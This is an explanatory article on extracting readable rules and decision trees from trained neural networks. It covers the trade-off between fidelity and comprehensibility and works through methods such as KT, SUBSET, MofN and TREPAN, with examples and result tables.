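# Fidelity versus comprehensibility in extracting rules from trained neural networks

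## What rule extraction is and how an extracted rule set is judged

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then rules, or a decision tree, that a person can read. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules it uses to decide, and rule extraction is meant to recover some of them. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to a routine that Stephen Gallant published in 1988 to explain the conclusions of a simple network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, gathered 89 papers on such methods. They found that many dated from the 1990s, and that research then declined before reviving when the opacity of networks became a practical worry again.

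In the doctoral thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) argues for training a network, rather than just a decision tree on the same examples, because networks predict better on some problems, and cites comparisons from 1989 to 1991. This argument is stronger now that deep networks have succeeded in computer vision, speech recognition and language processing. Craven also lists uses for a readable model. A doctor can check a diagnostic system before trusting it, a scientist can find an unnoticed regularity in the data, and an engineer can see which features to add or drop.

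### What a small network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction through layers of simple units. The input layer holds the features of a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Every later unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. For unit $i$ the sum is

$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \theta_i ,$$

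where $a_j$ is the output (or activation) of unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ the weight on the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $\theta_i$ the bias. The unit then applies an activation function to the sum. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The logistic function, common in the 1990s, smooths that step into an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, now common in deep networks, outputs the sum itself when it is positive and zero when it is not. Units that lie between the inputs and the output layer are hidden units. At the end some convention turns the output activations into an answer, for instance the class whose output unit has the highest activation.

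Craven gives a network small enough to solve by hand. It has one threshold unit, five true-or-false features $x_1$ to $x_5$ (true counts as 1, false as 0), weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. Three rules describe when its output is 1:

- if $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$;
- if $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$;
- if $x_1$ and $x_3$ and not $x_5$.

The middle rule is correct because when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and $x_5$ is 0, the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 whatever the other two features are, so the unit fires. Without "not $x_5$", the sum could fall to −3 and the rule would be wrong. Together, the three rules agree with the network on all 32 possible inputs, so they are an exact translation.

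When a network has one unit, its weights are nearly as easy to read as the rules, but hidden layers make the weights harder to interpret. Consider two true-or-false features and two ReLU units, $h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with output $h_1 - 2h_2$. The output is 1 when exactly one feature is true and 0 otherwise. All the input weights are positive, yet switching $x_1$ on raises the output if $x_2$ is off and lowers it if $x_2$ is on, so the weights from $x_1$ alone do not show the direction of its effect.

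Craven names this as one of three obstacles. Another is the number of parameters, which was already in the hundreds or thousands for a typical network in 1996. The third is that hidden units often learn distributed representations, in which a pattern of activation across many units encodes a feature that is meaningful to a doctor or a biologist, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Most hidden units may therefore have no sensible label individually.

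### The forms a rule set can take

The simplest form is the conjunctive rule, which joins terms (single conditions such as "age greater than 40") with "and" and gives an answer when all of them hold. Craven's three rules are conjunctive. A decision tree arranges terms as a series of questions leading from a root to a leaf that holds the answer. Each path from root to leaf translates into one if-then rule, so a tree can be rewritten as a rule set (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019, *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*). A tree for Craven's unit that tests one feature at a time, starting with $x_1$, needs six questions and seven leaves, three of which give the answer 1.

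An m-of-n rule fires when at least $m$ of its $n$ conditions hold. Craven's three rules can be combined into one, under which the unit fires if $x_1$ is true and at least two of "$x_2$", "$x_3$" and "not $x_5$" hold. The saving grows quickly; for example, a rule that requires any five of ten conditions replaces 252 conjunctive rules. Włodzisław Duch, in the tutorial page *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, calls m-of-n rules "sometimes more compact and comprehensible" than conjunctions. The "sometimes" is fair because a reader has to count how many conditions hold.

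Oblique rules put conditions on weighted sums of features. Craven's unit becomes the single condition $6x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 - 4x_5 > 9$. No rule set can be shorter, but this one only restates the network's own arithmetic with the bias moved to the other side of the inequality. For numerical features, a condition on one feature cuts the input space parallel to an axis, whereas a network unit usually cuts it at a slant. An oblique condition can make the slanted cut directly, while a tree with single-feature conditions has to approximate it in steps. Duch reports that oblique trees are smaller on some data, but that their rules are harder to understand because they combine inputs.

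### Where a method gets its rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules*, introduced the classification the field still uses, which sorts methods by five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal structure, the quality of the rules, how much computation the extraction takes, and whether the method works on any network or only on specially trained ones. Later authors have mostly relied on the second dimension.

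A decompositional method derives rules for each hidden and output unit from that unit's weights or activations, and then combines them. In another of Craven's examples, the output unit fires if any of three hidden units fires. Hidden unit $h_1$ fires if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true, $h_2$ fires if $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are true, and $h_3$ fires if $x_5$ is true. Substituting these rules into the output unit's rule gives a rule set in terms of the inputs alone. The output unit fires if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true, if $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are true, or if $x_5$ is true. The substitution depends on treating every hidden unit as either on or off, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe as a general assumption of decompositional methods.

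A pedagogical method feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs, and learns rules from these pairs as it would from any other data, without using the network's internal structure. It could try all 32 inputs to Craven's single unit, but for a real network it has to choose a sample. Because it needs only the outputs, it works on any model.

An eclectic method uses both sources. The 1995 definition, which *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) quotes, covers techniques that use knowledge of the architecture or the weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". Zhou's example is DEDEC, which, as Duch describes it, uses the weights to rank the input features by importance and then runs an ordinary rule learner on the important ones. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues returned to this classification in *The truth will come to light* (1998). Zhou credits them with a fourth class,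 compositional, for methods that fit none of the others, mainly those that extract state machines from networks with feedback loops.

The terms "local" and "global" can confuse readers of the older papers. Craven calls decompositional methods "local" and pedagogical methods "global". In current usage, a local explanation covers a single decision and a global one covers the whole model, so nearly everything in Craven's thesis would now be called global.

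### Four measures of quality

The 1995 survey proposed four measures for the rules themselves: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Let $X$ be a set of test inputs, $h(x)$ the correct answer for input $x$, $f_N(x)$ the network's answer and $f_R(x)$ the rule set's answer. Zhou writes

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}\left[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\right], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}\left[f_R(x) \neq h(x)\right].$$

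Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule set gives the same answer as the network, and accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct answer. Both depend on the set of inputs $X$ used to measure them, and high fidelity on one set doesn't guarantee high fidelity on other kinds of inputs.

Suppose a bank's network predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and a rule set extracted from it predicts repayment if income is above 40 and debt is below 10 (both in thousands), and default otherwise. The following results are for ten invented applicants.

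| Applicant | Income | Debt | Network | Rule set | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 5 | repay | repay | repaid |
| 2 | 62 | 8 | repay | repay | repaid |
| 3 | 48 | 3 | repay | repay | defaulted |
| 4 | 71 | 6 | repay | repay | repaid |
| 5 | 45 | 9 | repay | repay | defaulted |
| 6 | 90 | 25 | repay | default | repaid |
| 7 | 30 | 4 | default | default | defaulted |
| 8 | 25 | 12 | default | default | defaulted |
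| 9 | 38 | 2 | default | default | repaid |
| 10 | 41 | 20 | default | default | defaulted |

The rule set's prediction differs from the network's only for applicant 6, so its fidelity is 9/10, or 90%. The rule set is wrong about applicants 3, 5, 6 and 9, so its accuracy is 60%. The network is wrong about 3, 5 and 9, so its accuracy is 70%. Three of the rule set's four mistakes reproduce the network's. If applicant 6 had defaulted, the fidelity would still be 90%, but the rule set's accuracy would be 70% and the network's 60%.

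A rule set and the network it was extracted from can differ in accuracy only because of inputs on which they disagree, so their accuracies differ by at most one minus the fidelity. If the network's accuracy is 70% and the fidelity is 90%, the rule set's accuracy must be between 60% and 80%.

Consistency is the share of test inputs on which all the rule sets give the same answer when the network is trained several times and a rule set is extracted each time. Low consistency may come from the networks rather than the extraction method. If two training runs produce networks that disagree, faithful rule sets will disagree as well, and a method could be more consistent only by being less faithful to at least one of the networks.

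Comprehensibility is the only one of the four criteria that involves a reader, and researchers usually approximate it by counting. Zhou gives the standard counts, the number of rules and the number of terms per rule. Schaaf and colleagues use a tree's average path length, which is the average number of questions an input passes through before it reaches a leaf. For the six-question tree above, it is 2.25 over the 32 inputs. The oblique condition for the same unit counts as one rule with one term, which shows that these counts are only a rough measure of understanding. A separate, smaller literature reports experiments with actual readers.

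### Explaining a network, or learning from it

Zhou noticed that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When a network gets an input wrong and there are only two possible answers, a rule set that copies the mistake loses accuracy, and one that corrects it loses fidelity. This can happen in practice, since several groups had reported extracted rules that generalized better than the networks they came from. Zhou's own group had built a method that, depending on its settings, produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy or the reverse.

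Zhou argues that the choice of criteria depends on what the rules are for, and that the field had conflated two purposes. One is to use a network as a step toward a good predictor that people can read. The rule set then replaces the network, so accuracy matters and fidelity can be dropped, since there is no merit in reproducing the errors of a model that nobody will run. The other is to understand how a particular network behaves, in which case fidelity matters and accuracy can be dropped. For this purpose, Zhou even counts it as a defect if the rules are more accurate than the network. The limit above supports this view, since a rule set that is eight percentage points more accurate than its network must disagree with it on at least eight percent of the inputs. Zhou keeps consistency and comprehensibility as criteria for both purposes.

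He considered a readable predictor the main goal and explaining networks secondary. Craven leans the other way, defining the task as producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior", though in his thesis he also counts it a success when the extracted trees predict better than trees learned directly from the data. The split persists in work on models that pool the predictions of many decision trees. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, observe that earlier papers on extracting rules from such models compare predictive performance and neglect fidelity. They also note that a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the original, often has to grow more complex to imitate it well, which makes it harder to read.

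An auditor judging a network that someone else intends to run needs an explanation of that network, and cannot choose a better predictor instead. How closely can a rule set match the network while staying short enough for a person to read? If a short rule set cannot match it closely, what can the auditor still conclude about the network from those rules?

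## Reading rules off weights and hidden units in the early methods

The earliest rule extraction programs worked on small networks, mostly with true-or-false inputs, and treated extraction as a search. They generated candidate rules, checked each one against the network and kept those that held. In a conjunctive rule, each of $n$ features can appear as true, appear as false, or be left out, so there are $3^n$ possible rules, or 59,049 for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

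Saito and Nakano built one of the first such programs, a system for medical diagnosis, in 1988. According to Craven, they limited the search by capping the number of terms in a rule and trying only combinations of conditions that occurred in the training examples. To test a candidate rule, the program switched on the inputs that the rule required to be true, switched off all the others, and checked that the network gave the rule's answer. Then it switched on the inputs that the rule required to be false and checked that the answer changed. The program did not use the network's weights, so in current terms the method is pedagogical.

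This test can accept rules that are too general. Suppose the network gives the answer whenever $x_1$ is true and $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all false, and the cap allows two negative terms. The program will accept "$x_1$ and not $x_2$ and not $x_3$", because it never tests a case where $x_4$ is true. The caps didn't keep the output short either. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that, with at most four terms per rule, Saito and Nakano got more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik warn that the method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules".

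### Searching one unit at a time

The KT algorithm in Fu's *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991) instead searches each hidden and output unit separately. It produces confirming rules, which give conditions for the unit to be on, and disconfirming rules, which give conditions for it to be off. A later unit may need either kind, because a negative weight makes it matter when the earlier unit is off. Fu reports success in detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

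Searching inside a single unit cuts the number of candidate rules. If the incoming signals are never negative, a positive weight can only push the unit toward on, and a negative weight only toward off. A rule for the on state therefore needs each feature in only one of its two forms, asserted or negated. That leaves $2^n$ candidates, or 1,024 for ten features instead of 59,049.

A rewriting step that Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, use turns the search into plain addition. Wherever a weight is negative, replace the feature with its opposite, make the weight positive, and raise the unit's threshold by the same amount. (The threshold is the bias with its sign reversed.) The five-input unit from Craven's thesis, which fires when $6x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 - 4x_5 > 9$, becomes

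$$6\,[x_1] + 4\,[x_2] + 4\,[x_3] + 4\,[\text{not } x_5] > 13,$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The task is now to find every smallest set of conditions whose weights add up to more than 13. No single weight is enough, and the largest pair reaches only 10. The three triples that include $x_1$ reach 14, and the triple without it reaches 12. All four conditions together reach 18, but that set contains a triple that already works, so it adds nothing. The search ends with the three rules that the previous section listed. It can also skip some checks by trying the largest weights first, because if $x_1$ fails alone, no other single condition can succeed.

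### Counting the conjunctions

That unit needs only three rules, but other units need many more. Consider a unit with ten inputs, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 4.5, so that it fires when at least five inputs are on. No set of four inputs reaches the threshold, and every set of five does. The number of such sets is

$$\binom{10}{5} = \frac{10 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7 \cdot 6}{5 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = 252 .$$

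Each of the 252 sets becomes a conjunction of five terms, for 1,260 terms in all. The search also finds 386 larger sets that work, but it discards them because each contains one of the 252. All 252 are needed, because for any five inputs there is a case in which exactly those five are on, and only their own conjunction covers it. The equivalent m-of-n rule, "at least 5 of these 10", has ten terms.

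This is the worst case for ten inputs, because no set of conditions in a minimal list contains another, and Emanuel Sperner's 1928 theorem limits such a list to 252 sets. The number is smaller when the threshold is very low or very high. A unit that fires when any one of its ten inputs is on needs ten one-term rules, and a unit that fires only when all ten are on needs one rule. The worst case grows quickly with the number of inputs, and a unit that fires when any ten of twenty equally weighted inputs are on needs 184,756 conjunctions.

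Combining the rules for connected units multiplies these numbers. Suppose an output unit fires only when two hidden units are both on, and each hidden unit fires when any five of its own ten inputs are on. If the rules keep the hidden units as intermediate conclusions, there are 505 rules, 252 for each hidden unit and one for the output. If the rules refer only to the inputs, each conjunction for one hidden unit must be paired with each conjunction for the other, giving 63,504 conjunctions of ten terms each. The smaller set is easier to understand only if the hidden units represent something the reader can name.

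Programs of this kind therefore have to stop before the list is complete. Towell and Shavlik wrote SUBSET to represent the approach of Saito and Nakano and of Fu. For each unit, it looks for groups of positively weighted inputs whose combined weight exceeds the threshold, and then for groups of negatively weighted inputs that would cancel each positive group's surplus. It writes a rule that fires when the whole positive group is on and none of the cancelling groups is completely on. SUBSET limits the number of groups it collects rather than the length of a rule. Towell and Shavlik chose limits that gave around 300 rules per network, and note that a more accurate copy would generally need many more.

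### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often concealed m-of-n rules. In one of their examples, a unit's four conjunctions are the four ways of satisfying three out of four conditions. Their MofN algorithm looks for that structure directly. It treats inputs with nearly the same weight as interchangeable, so only the number of them that are on should matter.

1. The program sorts the links into clusters by weight. It starts with every link in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the two closest clusters until no two are within 0.25 of each other. The seven links form one cluster of four and one of three.
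2. It gives every link in a cluster the cluster's average weight, here 1.1 for the four links and 6.1 for the three.
3. It removes clusters that make no difference. If the threshold is 11, for instance, one heavy link and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two heavy links add up to 12.2, which is enough on its own. The light links can never change the outcome, so they go. The program also runs the training examples through the network and silences each cluster in turn. If silencing a cluster never switches the unit on any example where that matters for the right answer, the program removes that cluster too.
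4. It freezes the remaining weights and retrains the biases, since the earlier steps may have changed when the units fire. During this step it also makes the logistic function steeper, so that the units behave more like switches.
5. It writes each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. It removes the weights where it can. The seven-link unit becomes "at least 2 of these 3".

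The last step is harder when several clusters survive. In one of their examples, a unit fires when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. The program rewrites this as three rules: at least two of the first group are true; at least one of the first group and two of the second are true; or all of the second group are true. Plain conjunctions would require 19 rules. If removing the weights would take more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted sum.

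Clusters also make the search faster. Towell and Shavlik estimate that the running time of MofN grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially. But MofN loses some fidelity, because step 3 can delete a cluster that matters only for inputs unlike the training examples, and step 4 changes the biases. The rules from step 5 exactly restate the altered network, so only a comparison with the original network can show how much the two differ.

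Removing irrelevant links can make extracted rules much shorter. Liu and colleagues wrote an exact algorithm that looks for m-of-n rules without first removing any links. For a unit with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29, the correct rule is "at least 3 of the first 6". The seventh weight can never affect the outcome, but it keeps the algorithm from recognizing this rule, so the output is a long nested formula. They add that combining units across hidden layers can make the result very complicated. Nearly thirty years after MofN, they describe their methods as needing refinement before they are practical for large networks.

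### The tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik applied MofN to networks built by a system called KBANN rather than to ordinary networks. KBANN starts with rules from textbooks or the scientific literature and builds a network from them, with a unit for each conclusion. It adds weak links so that training can pick up information that the rules lack. After training, MofN turns the network back into rules. Starting from rules helps because the weights begin in clear clusters and the hidden units begin with names, so an extracted rule can refer to "the minus-10 region" instead of hidden unit 7. The names remain correct only if training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged. Towell and Shavlik found that it usually did, but they list large shifts in meaning among the method's limitations.

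There were two test problems. The first was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, from 57 consecutive positions in a sequence. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, and the starting rules classified none of the 106 as promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when it makes a protein. The data consisted of 1,000 examples, and the starting rules classified 61% of them correctly. Accuracy was measured on examples held out of training and averaged over ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation.

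SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 terms for the promoter networks and 364 rules with 1,072 terms for the splice-junction networks. MofN's rule sets were far smaller, with fewer rules than the starting rule sets and about the same number of terms, although these counts come from before step 6, which can add rules.

The longer rule sets were also less accurate. On promoters, MofN's rules did significantly better on unseen examples than SUBSET's rules and those of three programs that learn rules without a network, and about as well as the networks. On splice junctions, MofN, the networks and two of these rule learners did not differ significantly, while SUBSET was much worse. The third rule learner could not handle the problem. The fidelity figures, which come from the training examples, show the same pattern except in the last row.

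| Agreement with the network | Promoters, SUBSET | Promoters, MofN | Splice junctions, SUBSET | Splice junctions, MofN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training examples | 87% | 99% | 86% | 93% |
| Where the network was right | 90% | 98% | 87% | 95% |
| Where the network was wrong | 24% | 10% | 38% | 31% |

MofN's rules usually did not reproduce the network's mistakes. This hardly affects the overall figures, because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples. The omission is serious for an auditor, since those mistakes are a large part of what an audit is meant to find.

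Towell and Shavlik attribute the pattern to overfitting, in which a network picks up accidental features of its training examples. MofN deletes weak links, which are the most likely to reflect these features. In an earlier version of the promoter test, the rules had been more accurate than the networks. That advantage disappeared when they changed the training to reduce overfitting, which improved the networks and left the rules about as accurate as before. Results were similar on an artificial problem, recognizing cases in which exactly two of six conditions hold. This takes 15 conjunctions of six terms each, or a single rule that requires at least two of the conditions but not three or more. Whenever MofN learned this problem, it recovered the correct rule, usually from fewer examples than the network needed to classify every case correctly.

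MofN extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links, but they are not easy to read, and five of them still contain weighted sums. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", though much clearer than the network. A biologist could still learn something from how they differ from the starting rules, which required a match at every listed position and included a condition about the twist of the DNA helix. The extracted rules accept partial matches and omit that condition.

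SUBSET is a weak baseline. Towell and Shavlik wrote it themselves and describe it as a "straw man", although they also considered subset search the best published method. Two DNA problems are also a small sample. Whether a protein binds to DNA can depend on whether enough of several possible bonds form, which is naturally an m-of-n condition, and they acknowledge that their method may be especially suited to such problems.

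### Treating hidden units as switches

KT, SUBSET and MofN share the assumption of decompositional methods that each unit is either on or off, so their searches can add up whole weights. A unit with a logistic activation function, however, can output any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose an output unit fires when $4h_1 + 4h_2 > 5$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of two hidden units. If each hidden output is treated as either 0 or 1, the extracted rule is that the output unit fires when both hidden units are on, since one alone contributes only 4. Suppose any output above 0.5 counts as on. If both hidden units output 0.6, the rule fires, but the actual sum is 4.8 and the network's output unit does not fire. If the outputs are 0.95 and 0.4, the rule does not fire because $h_2$ counts as off, but the sum is 5.4 and the network's output unit fires. Treating hidden units as on or off therefore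 causes errors in both directions, even when the search over the weights is correct.

Towell and Shavlik did not consider the assumption very restrictive, because a steeper logistic function pushes outputs toward 0 or 1. But steepening the function also changes what the network computes. If the function in the example becomes five times as steep, the two hidden units that used to output 0.6 will output about 0.88, the sum will rise from 4.8 to about 7.1, and the output unit will now fire. The rule becomes correct because the network has changed, and whether the new network is as good as the old one depends on the retraining that follows.

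Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often take intermediate values. Output units can too. In a problem with several classes, a class can win with an activation of 0.4 if the others are lower, and rules that describe when each output unit is on would give no answer for that case. Craven adds that, with distributed representations, rules for individual units describe only fragments of a feature.

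Several groups responded by training networks to fit the assumption. Ishikawa added a penalty for intermediate hidden-unit outputs, which *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* gives as $c\sum_i \min(1-h_i,\,h_i)$. It is zero when every hidden unit outputs exactly 0 or 1 and largest when they all output 0.5. In 1995, Setiono and Liu pruned the network, grouped each hidden unit's outputs into a few discrete levels, so that a unit could have more than two states, and then retrained the network to make up for the rounding. Craven and Shavlik extended MofN to ordinary networks by adding a term to the training objective to draw the weights into clusters.

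These changes make extraction easier, but Craven argues that they leave the original problem unsolved. A network trained under special constraints may learn something different from an ordinary one, and may predict less accurately. Retraining also doesn't help an auditor, because it produces a different network from the one being audited. Other methods, such as Thrun's validity interval analysis, avoid the on-or-off assumption by working with ranges of activation.

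By 1996, Craven could cite Saito and Nakano, Towell and Shavlik, his own earlier work with Shavlik, and a 1995 paper by Thrun as evidence that conjunctive descriptions of networks are "often very large and incomprehensible". He also argued that rule sets built unit by unit tend to grow with the network, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated. The methods he reviewed also gave users no controlled way to trade some fidelity for a shorter rule set. He designed his own program, TREPAN, to provide one. It grows a decision tree by querying the network, without using the weights.

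## TREPAN: growing a decision tree by questioning the network

TREPAN is a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree, generating new inputs where it needs them and using the network to label them. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) had already proposed treating extraction as a learning problem instead of a search, and reported that this was more efficient than search-based methods. Their earlier program extracted conjunctive and m-of-n rules by checking whether the network gave the same answer for every input in a region. According to Craven, that is easy to check for a single unit but harder for a network with hidden layers. Separate rules also make it hard to find inputs that no rule covers yet, whereas in a decision tree every input ends at a leaf.

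Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in 1995. TREPAN needs only the network's answer to one complete input at a time. They call the network an oracle, a term from learning theory for a source that labels any input the learner submits. The oracle can also be a group of networks, and Craven later used groups of twenty that vote together.

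### How the tree grows

1. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and replaces their correct answers with the network's. It doesn't use the correct answers again.
2. It starts with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. It picks the leaf with the most room for improvement and gathers at least 1,000 inputs that reach it. If too few training examples do, the program generates the rest and the network labels them.
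4. It finds the test that best separates these inputs by the network's answer, and turns the leaf into a question with two new leaves.
5. It checks whether the inputs at each new leaf all get the same answer. If they do, the leaf is final, and if not, it joins the queue for expansion.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the queue is empty or the tree has 15 questions (internal nodes).

Step 3 solves a problem with ordinary tree learners, which have less data to choose each question as the tree gets deeper. Splitting 303 patients evenly four times leaves about 19 at each leaf, too few to choose a good fifth question. TREPAN can use 1,000 cases to choose a question at any depth.

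To generate an input, the program draws each feature separately from its marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. For a feature with a few possible values, it estimates this distribution by counting frequencies. For a numerical feature, it places a small bell curve on every observed value and adds the curves up. The input must also satisfy the conditions on the path to the leaf, so if the path requires an age above 50, the program draws only from that part of the age distribution.

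An m-of-n test on the path is harder to handle, because an input can satisfy it in several ways. In an example from Craven's thesis, $x_1$ is a number between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is true or false, and all values are equally likely. The path requires $x_1 > 0.4$ and at least one of "$x_1 < 0.6$" and "$x_2$ is true". Given the first requirement, these two conditions have probabilities 1/3 and 1/2. The program picks one of them to enforce, in proportion to those probabilities, so it enforces the condition on $x_2$ three times out of five. Then it draws the remaining values freely. The result isn't quite the joint distribution of the features given the path, although Craven describes it that way. Both conditions hold in 40% of the inputs the program generates, but in only 25% of independently drawn inputs that satisfy the path.

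### Choosing a leaf and a question

TREPAN expands the leaf $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \left(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\right),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone. Suppose 40% of inputs arrive at leaf A, and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them. The score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If 10% of inputs arrive at leaf B and the tree agrees with the network on half of them, the score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. TREPAN expands B first, although four times as many inputs arrive at A.

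The score is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and get a different answer from the network's, so it is the most that fidelity could gain there. If the tree matches the network everywhere else, its fidelity is 91%. Correcting every mismatch at B would raise it to 96%, and doing so at A would raise it to 95%. The score doesn't measure how many questions that would take. Craven compared this best-first order with growing the tree one full level at a time and found about the same fidelity on all six of his test problems. The practical advantage of best-first growth is that a user can stop at any number of questions instead of only at 1, 3, 7 or 15.

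TREPAN builds each question greedily, starting with the best test on a single feature. At each step, it adds one condition and either keeps the number of conditions that must hold or raises it by one. It compares candidates by gain ratio, a measure from Quinlan's tree learner C4.5. Gain ratio is the amount by which a test reduces uncertainty about the answer, divided by the uncertainty about the test's outcome. The division keeps a test from scoring low merely because it separates out a small group.

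Craven's five-input unit, which fires if $x_1$ is true and at least two of "$x_2$", "$x_3$" and "not $x_5$" hold, shows how this works. If all 32 inputs are equally common, the search goes as follows:

- The best single test is $x_1$, with a gain ratio of 0.31.
- Adding $x_2$ and requiring both raises it to 0.37.
- Adding $x_3$ and requiring all three raises it to 0.54.
- Adding "not $x_5$" and still requiring three raises it to 0.65, and no further addition helps.

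The first question is therefore whether at least three of the four conditions hold. The unit fires on eight of the ten inputs that pass, and a second question about $x_1$ separates those eight from the other two. The tree matches the unit exactly with two questions, whereas a tree that tests one feature per question needs six.

Greedy search can also miss a short rule. Craven's example is a network that requires two of "not $x_1$", "not $x_2$" and "not $x_3$". The single-feature tests "$x_1$" and "not $x_1$" are equally good, but a search that starts from "$x_1$" can't reach the rule. To avoid this, the version of TREPAN in his thesis keeps two candidates at each step.

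### When the program stops

With the settings in the 1995 experiments, a leaf becomes final when the program is 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs arriving there get the same answer. In his thesis, Craven works out how many inputs this takes if none of them is an exception:

$$m = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated share of exceptions and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the answer is 52 inputs. The test is economical, but it says little about rare behavior. If the network departs from its usual answer on one in a thousand of the inputs at a leaf, 52 draws will miss this 95% of the time.

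The other limit, 15 questions, is the size of a full tree four levels deep. Craven and Shavlik included it because in some problems only a very large tree can describe the network closely. The user sets the maximum size in advance, and the program makes the tree as faithful to the network as it can within that limit.

### Results on four problems

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with either no hidden layer or one hidden layer of up to 40 units. The networks were trained to diagnose heart disease, recognize promoters and protein-coding regions in DNA, and predict the party of members of Congress from their votes. For comparison, they ran C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a tree learner with m-of-n tests, directly on the training data. All the figures come from examples held out of training.

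| Problem | Examples | Features | TREPAN's fidelity | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | ID2-of-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Promoters | 468 | 57 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 64 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Voting | 435 | 15 | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% |

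On every problem, TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks and more accurate than the trees learned from the data. TREPAN's advantage over the other trees was statistically significant on every problem except promoters. Craven says in his thesis that he deliberately chose problems on which networks beat tree learners.

The trees were also small. Craven and Shavlik counted the questions in each tree and the symbols in those questions. An ordinary test counts as one symbol and an m-of-n test as $n$.

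| Problem | Questions: TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | Symbols: TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 47.5 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 155.0 | 66.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 | 455.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 77.3 |

The most striking result was on protein coding, where TREPAN used 10 questions against C4.5's 155 and was slightly more accurate. On the other three problems, TREPAN's trees had fewer questions than C4.5's but more symbols, most clearly on promoters.

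The promoter tree matches the correct answers more often (87.6%) than it matches the network it is supposed to describe (85.7%). The tree and the network disagree on 14.3% of the examples, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right each time. It follows from their accuracies that the network is right and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of all examples, and the reverse on about 5.7%. The tree therefore corrects more of the network's mistakes than it copies. In Zhou's terms, this tree is better as a replacement for the network than as an explanation of it.

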